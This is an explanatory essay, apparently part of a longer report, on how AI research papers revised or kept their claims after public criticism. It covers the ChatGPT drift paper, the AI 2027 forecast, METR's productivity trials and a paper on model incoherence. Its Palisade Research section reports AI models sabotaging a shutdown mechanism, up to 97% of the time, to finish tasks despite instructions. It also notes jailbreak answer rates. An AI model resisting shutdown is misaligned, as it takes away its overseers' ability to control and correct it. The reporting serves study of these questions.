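*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, responded to the same prompts. The prompts covered four tasks: maths problems, sensitive questions, writing code and visual puzzles. The abstract reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

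Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which OpenAI denied, and the paper seemed to prove them right. The Decoder's headline, "Study shows evidence of degradation in ChatGPT's performance since March", reflects that reading. Zou was more cautious, telling Fortune (2023) that the main message was that these models do drift and that people need to keep monitoring them.

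By July 19, a day or so after the paper appeared, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) had published a critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, in their newsletter. They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "composite" (not prime) would score 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. The 2.4% score was a warning sign, since tossing a coin would have scored about 50%.

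Narayanan and Kapoor then tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and that only their default answer had changed.

They also argued that a lower score need not mean a less capable model. A chatbot acquires most of its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, then shapes how the model responds. A fine-tuning update can make a model answer a particular prompt badly even though it could still do the task if asked differently.

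### What changed in each version

Chen and colleagues submitted a second version to arXiv on August 1, 13 days after the critique was public, and a third later.

| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks listed in the abstract | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Numbers tested | 500 primes | 500 primes and 500 composites | Same as v2 |
| GPT-4's accuracy, March to June | 97.6% to 2.4% | 84% to 51% | Same as v2 |
| Abstract's description of GPT-4 | "very good", then "very poor" | "reasonable", then "poor" | Same as v2 |
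| Abstract's explanation of the drop | None | June GPT-4 less often reasons step by step when asked | The same, plus a decline in following instructions |
| Code test repeated without formatting errors | No | Yes | Yes |

The correction is in v2, so someone who compares only the first and latest versions would date it too late and could think a quick response was slow.

The reported drop in accuracy shrank from 95 percentage points to 33, a change far above the 10% threshold for counting a claim as changed. The claim's scope also changed, from recognising primes to telling primes from composites. All three abstracts include the broader claim that the behaviour of the "same" AI service can change substantially in a short time.

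The original figures are still in the later versions, but readers have to work them out. Chen and colleagues included a grid in v2 showing how often GPT-4 gave each answer for each kind of number. In March it correctly called a number prime in 48.8% of all 1,000 questions. Since half of the questions were about primes, that is 97.6% of the primes. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| GPT-4 version | Correct on primes | Correct on composites | Correct overall |
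|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The numbers in v1 were accurate for the questions asked, but v1 wrongly presented a test containing only primes as a test of whether GPT-4 could identify them.

The overall score depends on the mix of primes and composites. About 89% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range in the test, are composite. At the error rates in the table, GPT-4's June version would score about 89% on a random sample from that range and its March version about 73%, so the paper's example would have shown an improvement. An equal split is fairer because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, and by that standard the June version did no better than guessing.

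The March version of GPT-4 could have scored about 84% on the revised test by checking only each number's last digit. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the whole range, and about two-thirds of such numbers end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those composite and everything else prime would give that score. This doesn't show that GPT-4 used the shortcut, but the overall score doesn't rule it out.

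Narayanan and Kapoor had guarded against the shortcut by using only composites that were the product of two primes and had no factor below 30. Only about 5% of the composites in the range meet that condition. This probably explains why the two teams disagreed about the March version. That version could recognise obvious composites, which are the majority, but tended to call the difficult ones prime.

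Chen, Zaharia and Zou later presented the maths and code results at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop in *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*, with the corrected figures of 84% and 51%. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the full paper in 2024, and the abstract reprinted in infoDOCKET's *Journal Article* (2024) lists the revised version's seven tasks.

In August 2026, DAIR.AI's study page for *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* still gave the old figures for the drop, 97.6% to 2.4%. The correction also confused at least one reader of the critique, who commented that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about the primes. The reader quoted the paper's description of its 500 composite numbers, which wasn't in the version the two had criticised.

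### The code-generation test

The same critique covered a second result. Chen and colleagues had given the models 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, and asked for code only. They called an answer "directly executable" if LeetCode accepted it. The share of directly executable answers fell from 52% in March to 10% in June for GPT-4, and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5.

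The June models had added formatting marks around the code, which make it display neatly in a chat window, and LeetCode rejected the answers because of those marks. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the test penalized models for trying to be helpful, and that Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code was correct.

The second complaint was not quite right. According to Startup Daily, the first version of the study already sent the answers to LeetCode, which runs code against tests. But the formatting marks alone were enough to fail an answer, so the score mixed up whether the code worked with whether the model had followed the formatting instruction. The critics were right that the score didn't show GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

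In v2, Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code and submitted the answers again:

| Model | Accepted as written, March to June | Accepted after removing other text, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% to 10% | 52% to 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% to 2% | 46% to 48% |

Measured this way, GPT-4 had improved by 18 percentage points. That is nine more problems solved out of only 50, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but there is no sign of a decline.

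All three versions of the abstract say that both models made more formatting mistakes in code in June, which was accurate from the start. None of them mentions that GPT-4 solved more of the problems once the extra text was removed. Taken alone, this part of the revision adds a caveat.

### Did the critics cause the revision?

Chen and colleagues don't say in v2 or v3 that an earlier version of the paper tested only primes, or that critics had pointed this out. Both versions describe the June GPT-4's tendency to call nearly every number composite and add, "Similar findings have been recently reported," citing Narayanan and Kapoor. The conclusion of v3 thanks "the many people who have provided helpful feedback" without naming anyone.

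A citation for similar findings does not meet the evidence grade "stated by the authors", because it makes the critics sound as if they reached the same result independently. But it does prove that Chen and colleagues knew of the critique, and their reference list shows that they consulted it on July 31, the day before they submitted v2.

In the new test, Chen and colleagues also added 500 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the same number and range that the critics had used. On its own, this match is only moderate evidence that the critique prompted the change, because anyone balancing a set of 500 primes would probably do the same.

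The number 19997 is a better clue. Narayanan and Kapoor had quoted the March version of GPT-4's answer about it to argue that the models only pretended to check for divisors. GPT-4 listed every prime it needed to try, then stated, without showing any division, that none of them divided 19997. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that printing the remainder for each possible divisor would be clear evidence of real reasoning.

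In v2, Chen and colleagues printed the same answer as an example of correct reasoning. They also reported that when they asked the question again, GPT-4 gave a longer answer that checked each divisor separately. The appendix of v3 shows that answer, with a quotient for every division, which is close to what the critics had asked for. Chen and colleagues say 19997 was among eight numbers they picked at random to inspect. A random pick of eight from 1,000 questions would include it less than 1% of the time, so some influence from the critique is more likely than coincidence.

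The inspection only partly answered the objection. GPT-4 reached the right conclusion for seven of the eight numbers, and Chen and colleagues judged its logic mostly sound. For 4323, it wrote that dividing by 3 leaves a remainder, but 4323 divided by 3 is exactly 1441. Eight answers are too few to show how the model usually worked, and the critics had built their composites to expose shortcuts that ordinary composites would not reveal.

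The corrected prime figures are therefore graded "matched in content". Nobody has documented a rival cause. The retest of the code gets the same grade, though the case is weaker because Chen and colleagues already knew that the extra marks explained the failures. Removing them and trying again was an obvious next step.

The other additions in v2 probably had little to do with the critique. They include an opinion survey with 1,506 questions, a medical licensing exam and a set of questions that require looking things up in Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues described the paper as part of a long-term study to which they were adding benchmarks. They may also have started the new tests before the critique, since two weeks is a short time to run so many.

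One new maths task could be a response to the criticism. Models had to count "happy numbers", which eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly replace them with the sum of the squares of their digits. Since the answer is a count, a model can't do well just by favouring yes or no. GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, so the paper's evidence for a large change in behaviour no longer depended on the prime-number task.

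But results on the new task also support the critics' distinction between capability and behaviour. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The March version did better only with the instruction, which it followed by writing about 2,200 characters of working on average. The June version's answers averaged 10 characters because it had stopped showing the working that made the March version accurate.

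### A new claim in the third version

In v3, Chen and colleagues added a sentence to the abstract stating that GPT-4's "ability to follow user instructions has decreased over time" and that this is one common factor behind the other changes. To test the idea, they gave GPT-4 simple instructions that had nothing to do with knowledge or reasoning.

When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied in 99.5% of cases in March and 0.5% in June. The June version did use brackets, but it capitalised the first letter, which counted as a failure. Compliance with an instruction to avoid saying "sorry" or "as an AI model" fell from 74% to 19%, which is harder to dismiss as a technicality.

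GPT-4's accuracy changed by no more than four percentage points on three formatting instructions given one at a time, such as adding a comma after each word. It fell further when the model had to follow two at once, by 24 points for one pair. The evidence for a general decline is therefore mixed, and part of it depends on the same kind of strict scoring that had made the code results look worse than they were.

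Version 2 had not persuaded Narayanan and Kapoor, who repeated in a talk on October 4, 2023, that there was no evidence of lost capability and said users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. The abstract of version 3 uses the word "ability", which is close to the "capability" they objected to. The new sentence strengthens the paper's explanation for the drift, while the corrected prime figures weaken its best-known example.

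### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, a team including the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Alongside it they released a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, defined as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The team meant the model to show readers why 2027 was a plausible year.

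The team used two methods. The simpler one extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete until it reached the level of a superhuman coder. The other started from the date when AI systems would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, and estimated how long it would take to get from there to real work at an AI company. Critics and the team argued mainly about the first method.

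If the time horizon has to double n times and each doubling takes d months, the model's basic estimate is n × d months until a superhuman coder. The model then adjusts this estimate because doublings may get faster as AI systems improve, and because AI tools may speed up AI research itself, which would bring every later step forward.

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique that called the timeline models "bad" in its title. One objection was that the model did not reproduce the past when run for earlier dates. Its results matched neither plausible figures for how much AI had already been speeding up research nor METR's observed time horizons.

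The cause was largely a bug. In the model, AI speeds up research slightly today and much more by the time a superhuman coder exists, and the code calculated the speedups in between incorrectly. To use invented numbers, if the remaining research would take 36 months without AI, it would take 24 months with an average speedup of 1.5, but 30 months with a speedup of 1.2. Fixing the bug moved the forecast later by about nine months.

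Months after publishing the model, the *AI 2027* team acknowledged in a detailed reply that they had not run a backcast beforehand, and said they had been lucky the corrected version did as well as it did. With the bug fixed, the estimated research speedups for past dates looked much better, as did the version of the model in which doublings get faster, but the version with a constant doubling time looked worse. The team also cautioned against relying too heavily on backcasts, since METR's trend is noisy and combines three sets of tasks with different properties.

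### From August 2027 to November 2029

The team had offered a bounty for finding problems in the model, and it paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After the team addressed the bugs and other weaknesses they raised and made a few improvements of its own, the model's median date for a superhuman coder, the date by which one is 50% likely to exist, moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

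Both dates come from the time-horizon method with Lifland's inputs, so they don't represent every forecast the team made. The corrected figure was also a recalculation of the old model. By the time of the reply, the team was preparing a substantially different model, which it expected to give longer timelines than the original.

Fixing titotal's bug alone accounts for only nine months of the 27-month shift. The rest came from Johnson's points, titotal's suggested improvements and the team's own changes, but the team didn't say how much each contributed. It described the effect of its own changes as relatively small. It made them in the month after the April release, before titotal published the critique, so titotal can't have prompted them. The effects may also not add up, since the effect of correcting the research speedup can depend on what else has changed.

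For the nine months, the link between critique and correction is very clear, because the team named the critic and the bug, estimated the effect and paid for the report. The link is graded "stated by the authors".

The team might eventually have found the bug without titotal, but it had published the model without running the check that exposed the bug. A bounty like the team's can make outside criticism more likely to lead to changes, because it gives people a reason to look for errors and commits the authors to taking those errors seriously.

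The team said that a correction of this size was normal in a young field and gave two examples of mistakes in other forecasts. One estimated that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computing power than running GPT-4, which Kokotajlo considered far too high. The other was a well-known model by the researcher Tom Davidson. The team thought that correcting some of its key inputs would move its median from about 2040 to about 2030. These examples support the claim that errors are common, but they also suggest that readers should put little trust in the median of any such model until other people have checked it.

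### What the AI 2027 team rejected

The team disagreed with most of titotal's critique and denied that the model was bad. The biggest technical dispute was over whether the doubling time would keep shrinking, which forecasters call superexponential growth. The original model gave this a 45% weight, which titotal thought was too high.

Another invented example shows why the weight matters. Suppose AI systems can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the horizon doubles in six months. Ten doublings bring it to 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. If every doubling takes six months, that takes 60 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is

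6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 39 months.

That is 21 months sooner, a difference nearly as large as the effect of all the corrections to the real model. With the shrinking doubling time, any number of doublings also takes less than 60 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite at 60 months.

The team defended an infinite horizon as a realistic outcome. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, so an AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length would have no length at which it starts to fail, and its horizon would be infinite. With a constant doubling time the horizon always stays finite, so the doubling time must shorten at some point if such systems are ever to exist.

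This argument doesn't establish when growth starts to accelerate. Growth could stay close to constant for years and accelerate only after the superhuman coder has arrived. The argument also depends on measuring tasks by how long they take people. Some critics prefer a measure of difficulty such as the number of steps in a task, and a system that surpasses people would not necessarily have an infinite score on that measure.

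The team's second argument was that longer tasks depend more on the same few skills, namely planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, which a system can apply repeatedly once it gets better at them. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should therefore be easier than going from one minute to two. This is plausible, but METR's data are not yet enough to tell whether the trend is constant or accelerating.

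This objection mattered most to the model's structure, and the team conceded that its original reasoning on the point was underdeveloped and badly presented. But the critique led the team to explain its view more fully and to conclude that 45% had been too low.

titotal had also shown that many different curves fit the past data and give very different futures. The team agreed, and said titotal's section on this would have suited the team's own blog, but did not change the forecast.

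titotal had also argued that people should not base life decisions on models with weak theory and little testing. Lifland replied that they can't avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to make some assumption about how soon AI will change the job, and ignoring the possibility amounts to assuming that it is far off. He thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. The bug is a reason for caution here, since a precise date from a model can seem more reliable than a guess even when the code contains a serious mistake.

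*AI 2027* has kept its title, although the corrected median for this method is nearly two years after the end of 2027. The title isn't wrong, since the model still gave a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by then and the team said it had never asked people to trust the model completely. But most people remember the year in the title and are unlikely to see a correction in a technical reply.

### Classifying the two cases

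The *AI 2027* forecast counts as a safety result because the team presented it as preparation for danger and compared it to military war games about an invasion of Taiwan. Its prediction of a capability would not be enough by itself.

The ChatGPT paper is only adjacent to AI safety. Its main claim is about whether a commercial service behaves consistently, and its prime-number test measures mathematical accuracy. It also includes safety results. In v3, GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, it answered 78% and 31%. But Narayanan and Kapoor didn't dispute those results, and the paper isn't famous for them. The strict count excludes the paper for the same reason it excludes FrontierMath.

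| Document and claim | Type | Outcome | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT paper: drop in prime-number accuracy | Adjacent | Claim change, weaker | Matched in content |
| ChatGPT paper: code generation | Adjacent | Added caveat; abstract unchanged on this point | Matched in content |
| ChatGPT paper: decline in following instructions | Adjacent | Claim change, stronger | Timing only |
| *AI 2027*: median date for a superhuman coder | Safety result | Claim change, weaker | Stated by the authors, who tied about nine of the 27 months to titotal's bug |

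## Results kept with caveats, new experiments or no change

Chen and colleagues and the *AI 2027* team both gave up a headline number after criticism, but other authors kept theirs. METR kept the main result of a 2025 trial of AI coding tools and added caveats in the appendix. Palisade Research kept the most striking figure in its study of AI models that avoid being shut down, but changed the title. Authors may keep a criticized result because they are stubborn or because it is right.

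### METR's developer productivity trial

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the tools made them slower. The team recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour.

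Each developer listed real tasks from their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

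The 19% comes from a regression, which estimates the effect of AI while allowing for how hard each task was:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε covers everything else. The slowdown is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.174 gives 19%. Adjusting for the forecast matters because the tasks in the AI condition happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. Comparing the raw average times gives a slowdown of 34%.

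### The objections to the trial

METR released the paper on July 10, 2025. The next day, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) wrote in *Are developers finally out of a job* that the error bars were "made up". Standard error bars assume that one task doesn't affect the next, but the developers chose the order of their tasks and might have tired, or got better at using Cursor, as they went. Recht also objected that the regression assumes AI has the same effect on everyone. He would have preferred METR to report only the averages and their spread, and he asked it to release the data in a simple file. Akhil Rao had already pointed out on Bluesky that the interval nearly reached zero.

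Recht's preferred summary would have shown a larger slowdown, since the raw averages differ by 34%. He objected to the precision of the estimate, but accepted that people are too optimistic about what AI coding tools will do for productivity.

Other critics blamed inexperience. On July 12, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that 56% of the developers had never used Cursor before, and he suspected that they were slower because they were still learning. His best evidence was the paper's finding that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had been faster with AI.

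Nate Rush, one of the paper's two lead authors, had answered Willison on Hacker News. He wrote that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools than those in this study. He also warned that heavy AI users may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. He agreed that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, but said the study couldn't test that.

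*On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a review on LessWrong, credits Emmett Shear with the fullest version of the argument that the developers were inexperienced with Cursor, and finds it fairly convincing. Someone who had advised METR on the statistics disagreed in the comments. By the end of the study, 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor. The experts who forecast the result predicted a large speedup even though METR had told them that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor before. The true figure was 44%.

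### What METR added to the paper

The first arXiv version is dated July 12, 2025. A later version has the same title, the same 19% and almost the same abstract.

| | First arXiv version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown in the abstract | 19% | 19% |
| Possible explanations examined | 20 | 21 |
| Explanations with an unclear effect | 9 | 10 |
| Confidence intervals | Assume that times vary equally with and without AI | Drop that assumption and compare several other methods |
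| Bias in who agreed to take part | No section | New section |
| Developers with over 50 hours of Cursor use | One | One in the chart, with a second in a footnote |

The new section on uncertainty addresses a weakness in the study. If a developer's tasks resemble one another, 246 tasks from 16 people provide less evidence than 246 independent results. Becker and colleagues recalculated the interval with methods that allow for this, and most gave similar results. One, which repeatedly drew a random set of developers and then a random set of tasks from each, gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval starts at 2%, so it wouldn't have to widen much to include zero.

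This answers only part of Recht's objection. If developers tended to leave the AI tasks until they were tired, the estimate itself would be wrong, and a better error bar would not help. Becker and colleagues listed task order as a possible source of bias in the first version, and it is still on the list.

According to the new section on recruitment, developers who rely heavily on AI may have declined to join a study in which they couldn't use it for half their tasks. The evidence, given in a footnote, is a comment from one participant rather than a public critic. The participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to take part again because of this restriction.

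Another footnote makes the evidence that Willison quoted for a learning curve much weaker. After publication, a second developer told the team that they had misreported their own experience with Cursor, which they had used for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down, and counting their tasks in the most experienced group changes that group's result from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle whether there is a learning curve. Becker and colleagues left the chart unchanged so that they treated every developer's self-report in the same way.

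The only new number in the abstract is the count of explanations, which isn't part of the headline claim. METR explained in an August 2025 essay why it had led with the slowdown. It had considered emphasising that developers overestimate the benefits of AI, because the evidence for that was stronger and more likely to apply elsewhere, but decided that this would underplay the slowdown it had measured. METR also conceded Rao's point that the interval ends close to zero, but said it had weighed this while writing the paper.

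The trial only just qualifies for the tally. Its abstract is about productivity, but METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) calls the method promising for "early warning of AI R&D automation", which presents the work as a way to detect a risk. The outcome is an added caveat. The uncertainty section came after Recht's post and concerns the same error bars, but it doesn't fix the defect he named. Neither that section nor the recruitment section mentions a critic, so the evidence grade is "timing only".

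The progress report also lists the trial's data and code, which Recht had asked for. Research teams often release these anyway, so his request may have made no difference.

### The 2026 change of study design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) announced in February that the results were unreliable and that it would change the design.

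| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

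Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of the time AI saves, as an invented example shows. A developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, five take 20 minutes and five take 70, so the average falls to 45 minutes, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds three of the 20-minute tasks, the remaining seven average about 56 minutes, and the trial finds a saving of only 7%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

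METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, giving every developer the same fixed tasks, and having each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. It attributed the redesign to what participants said and did, and named no outside critic, so the evidence grade is "none". The new figures are also not a retraction of the old one, because the original title and abstract limit the claim to AI tools from early 2025.

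Readers have misreported the second trial in both directions. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post from April, corrected people who claimed that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, made the opposite mistake and reported that the estimate for the original developers was essentially unchanged. METR's own wording, "a speedup of -18%", may be to blame. The minus sign means less time, but someone who took a negative speedup to mean a slowdown would get an 18% slowdown, almost the same as the original 19%.

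### Palisade Research and shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems could escape human control, tested whether AI models would let themselves be shut down. The models answered a series of simple questions, and partway through they learned that asking for the next one would run a script that shut them down. If a model still answered later questions, the researchers counted it as resisting shutdown. According to the abstract of *Shutdown Resistance in LLMs*, the study covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism.

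A model could resist shutdown to protect itself, or because shutdown got in the way of a task it had been told to finish. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined the second explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They analysed the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. On this view, Palisade had given the model two conflicting instructions without making clear which mattered more.

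Palisade tested clearer instructions too. Its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes a series of increasingly forceful prompts. One asked the model to "please allow yourself to be shut down", another changed this to "YOU MUST", and the strongest added that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance to shutdown, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

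The strongest prompt leaves little doubt about which instruction should take priority, so Palisade's tests bear directly on the objection. They don't fully settle it, because small details of a prompt can greatly affect a model's behavior. For instance, Palisade found that models were less likely to comply when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It is unclear whether Palisade ran the clearer prompts before or after seeing the Google DeepMind analysis.

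The two teams also disagree less than their titles suggest. A model that sabotages a shutdown script to finish a set of easy questions is failing to follow instructions, which could be dangerous even if the model has no wish to survive. But the remedy depends on the cause, because a developer could fix an ambiguous instruction with one sentence, while no wording would presumably remove a drive to survive.

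The journal version of *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) kept the most striking number. Its abstract reports that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even after an explicit instruction not to. By then, the objection that ambiguity might explain the result was already well known. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication attempt that grew out of a December 2025 project sprint, presents ambiguity as the main rival explanation.

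The later version adds a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 98%. The interval shows how much the rate would vary if someone repeated the same trials, but not how much it would change if the prompt were worded differently, which is what the critics had asked about.

The title changed more than the number did. "Some Frontier LLMs" covers fewer systems than "LLMs", and "Incomplete Tasks Induce" adds a cause. The narrower scope fits the results better. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets one of the thirteen models aside and argues that most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance. It also separates three claims that are easy to run together:

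1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Some future systems will probably do the same unless developers intervene.
3. Some future systems will probably resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

Palisade's experiment is direct evidence only for the first claim. The new title makes it harder to mistake the experiment for evidence for the third claim.

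This is a claim change, like METR's addition of "Software" to its title. The new title weakens the claim by narrowing its scope, but it also claims more than the old title by naming a cause, even though that cause is less alarming than a survival drive.

The grade is "timing only" rather than "matched in content". The new cause is close to what Rajamanoharan and Nanda found, but the abstract that circulated under the old title already says that models subverted the mechanism "to complete that task". The journal's reviewers could also have asked for a more precise title. The grade would rise if Schlatter and colleagues credited the Google DeepMind analysis, or if the reviews showed that no reviewer had raised the point.

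### The "hot mess" paper

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. A system might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" that behaves unpredictably and pursues no goal. The abstract concludes that future AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Critics on LessWrong reportedly said this conclusion went beyond what the experiments showed.

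To measure incoherence, Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose errors follow no pattern scores 1.

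This ratio can be high for a very good model. One of the tests was SWE-bench, in which a model fixes problems in real software and automated tests check the result. A constructed example with a single automated test shows what happens to the ratio as a model improves:

| Attempts passed, out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
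| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

If p is the share of attempts that pass, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence score, which is variance divided by error, is p. The model that almost always succeeds therefore gets the highest score. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors and still be more incoherent by their measure. But someone who reads in the abstract that "more capable models are more incoherent" will probably imagine something more chaotic than the model in the last row.

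This doesn't explain away their main finding, that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and the more actions they take. For each SWE-bench task, Hägele and colleagues compared runs that took more steps than usual with runs that took fewer. The average scores were similar, but the longer runs were more incoherent. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence, as did combining several answers. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling rather than the cause of its inconsistency. Neither remedy appears in the abstract.

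The evidence on model size is also mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. The largest model had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small compared with the systems whose risks the abstract discusses. The other evidence on size came from small models trained on an artificial task and from a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, animals, people and organisations.

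The reported criticism is therefore partly justified. Exam questions and coding tests can show whether a model's mistakes are consistent, but none of these tasks gave a model a long-term goal. The abstract does include hedges such as "in several settings" and "this suggests", and it states that the effect of model size depends on the experiment.

The tally leaves this paper out, because a reported objection is not a dated public critique.

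| Document | Outcome | Did the abstract's claims change? | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's productivity trial | Added caveat | No | Timing only |
| METR's second trial and redesign | Separate document; the original claim stands | Not applicable | None |
| Palisade's shutdown study | Claim change, mixed: narrower scope, named cause | The 97% stayed; the title changed | Timing only |
| *The Hot Mess of AI* | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |

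### What an unchanged abstract can mean

An unchanged abstract does not necessarily mean that the critique was wrong or that the authors ignored it. METR, for example, kept the abstract of its trial unchanged for different reasons depending on the objection.

Sometimes a critique is weaker than it first looks. Willison's theory that the developers lacked experience fitted the data in July 2025, but it lost much of its support when a second experienced developer corrected their records. If METR had rewritten its abstract around the learning curve that July, it would have had to revise it again.

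In other cases the authors understand the objection and disagree. METR knew that the slowdown was less certain than the gap between what developers believed and what happened, but still thought the slowdown belonged in the headline. A critic can reasonably dispute that choice of emphasis without finding an error in the data.

Authors may also respond somewhere else. Rush replied on Hacker News, and METR put its new error bars in an appendix.

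Some authors move on because revising an old paper benefits them little and a new study may look like a better use of their time. METR put its effort into a second trial instead of reworking the first paper's summary. This explanation is the hardest to confirm, because authors who have lost interest in a paper rarely say so.

The abstract may already contain the caveat. In the first version, METR wrote that the influence of "experimental artifacts cannot be entirely ruled out", which covers much of what Recht later argued. He thought the problem deserved more weight than METR had given it, and adding a sentence would not have settled that disagreement.

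| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The critique was wrong | New data or a repeat of the test goes against it |
| The authors disagree | They state the objection accurately and explain why they reject it |
| They replied elsewhere | A dated comment, appendix or follow-up post answers the specific point |
| They moved on | They publish newer work on the question and leave the old text alone |
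| The caveat was already there | The first version's abstract includes it |

Without evidence of this kind, readers can learn very little from an unchanged abstract about who was right, because most abstracts keep their conclusions whether or not anyone objects. Suppose that authors leave the abstract alone 97% of the time when a critique is wrong and 80% of the time when it is right. These numbers are invented, but they allow for authors being slow to admit mistakes. An unchanged abstract is then only about 1.2 times as likely if the critic was wrong as if the critic was right. A reader who had put the chance that the critic was wrong at 50% should raise it to about 55%.

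### How much weight abstracts deserve

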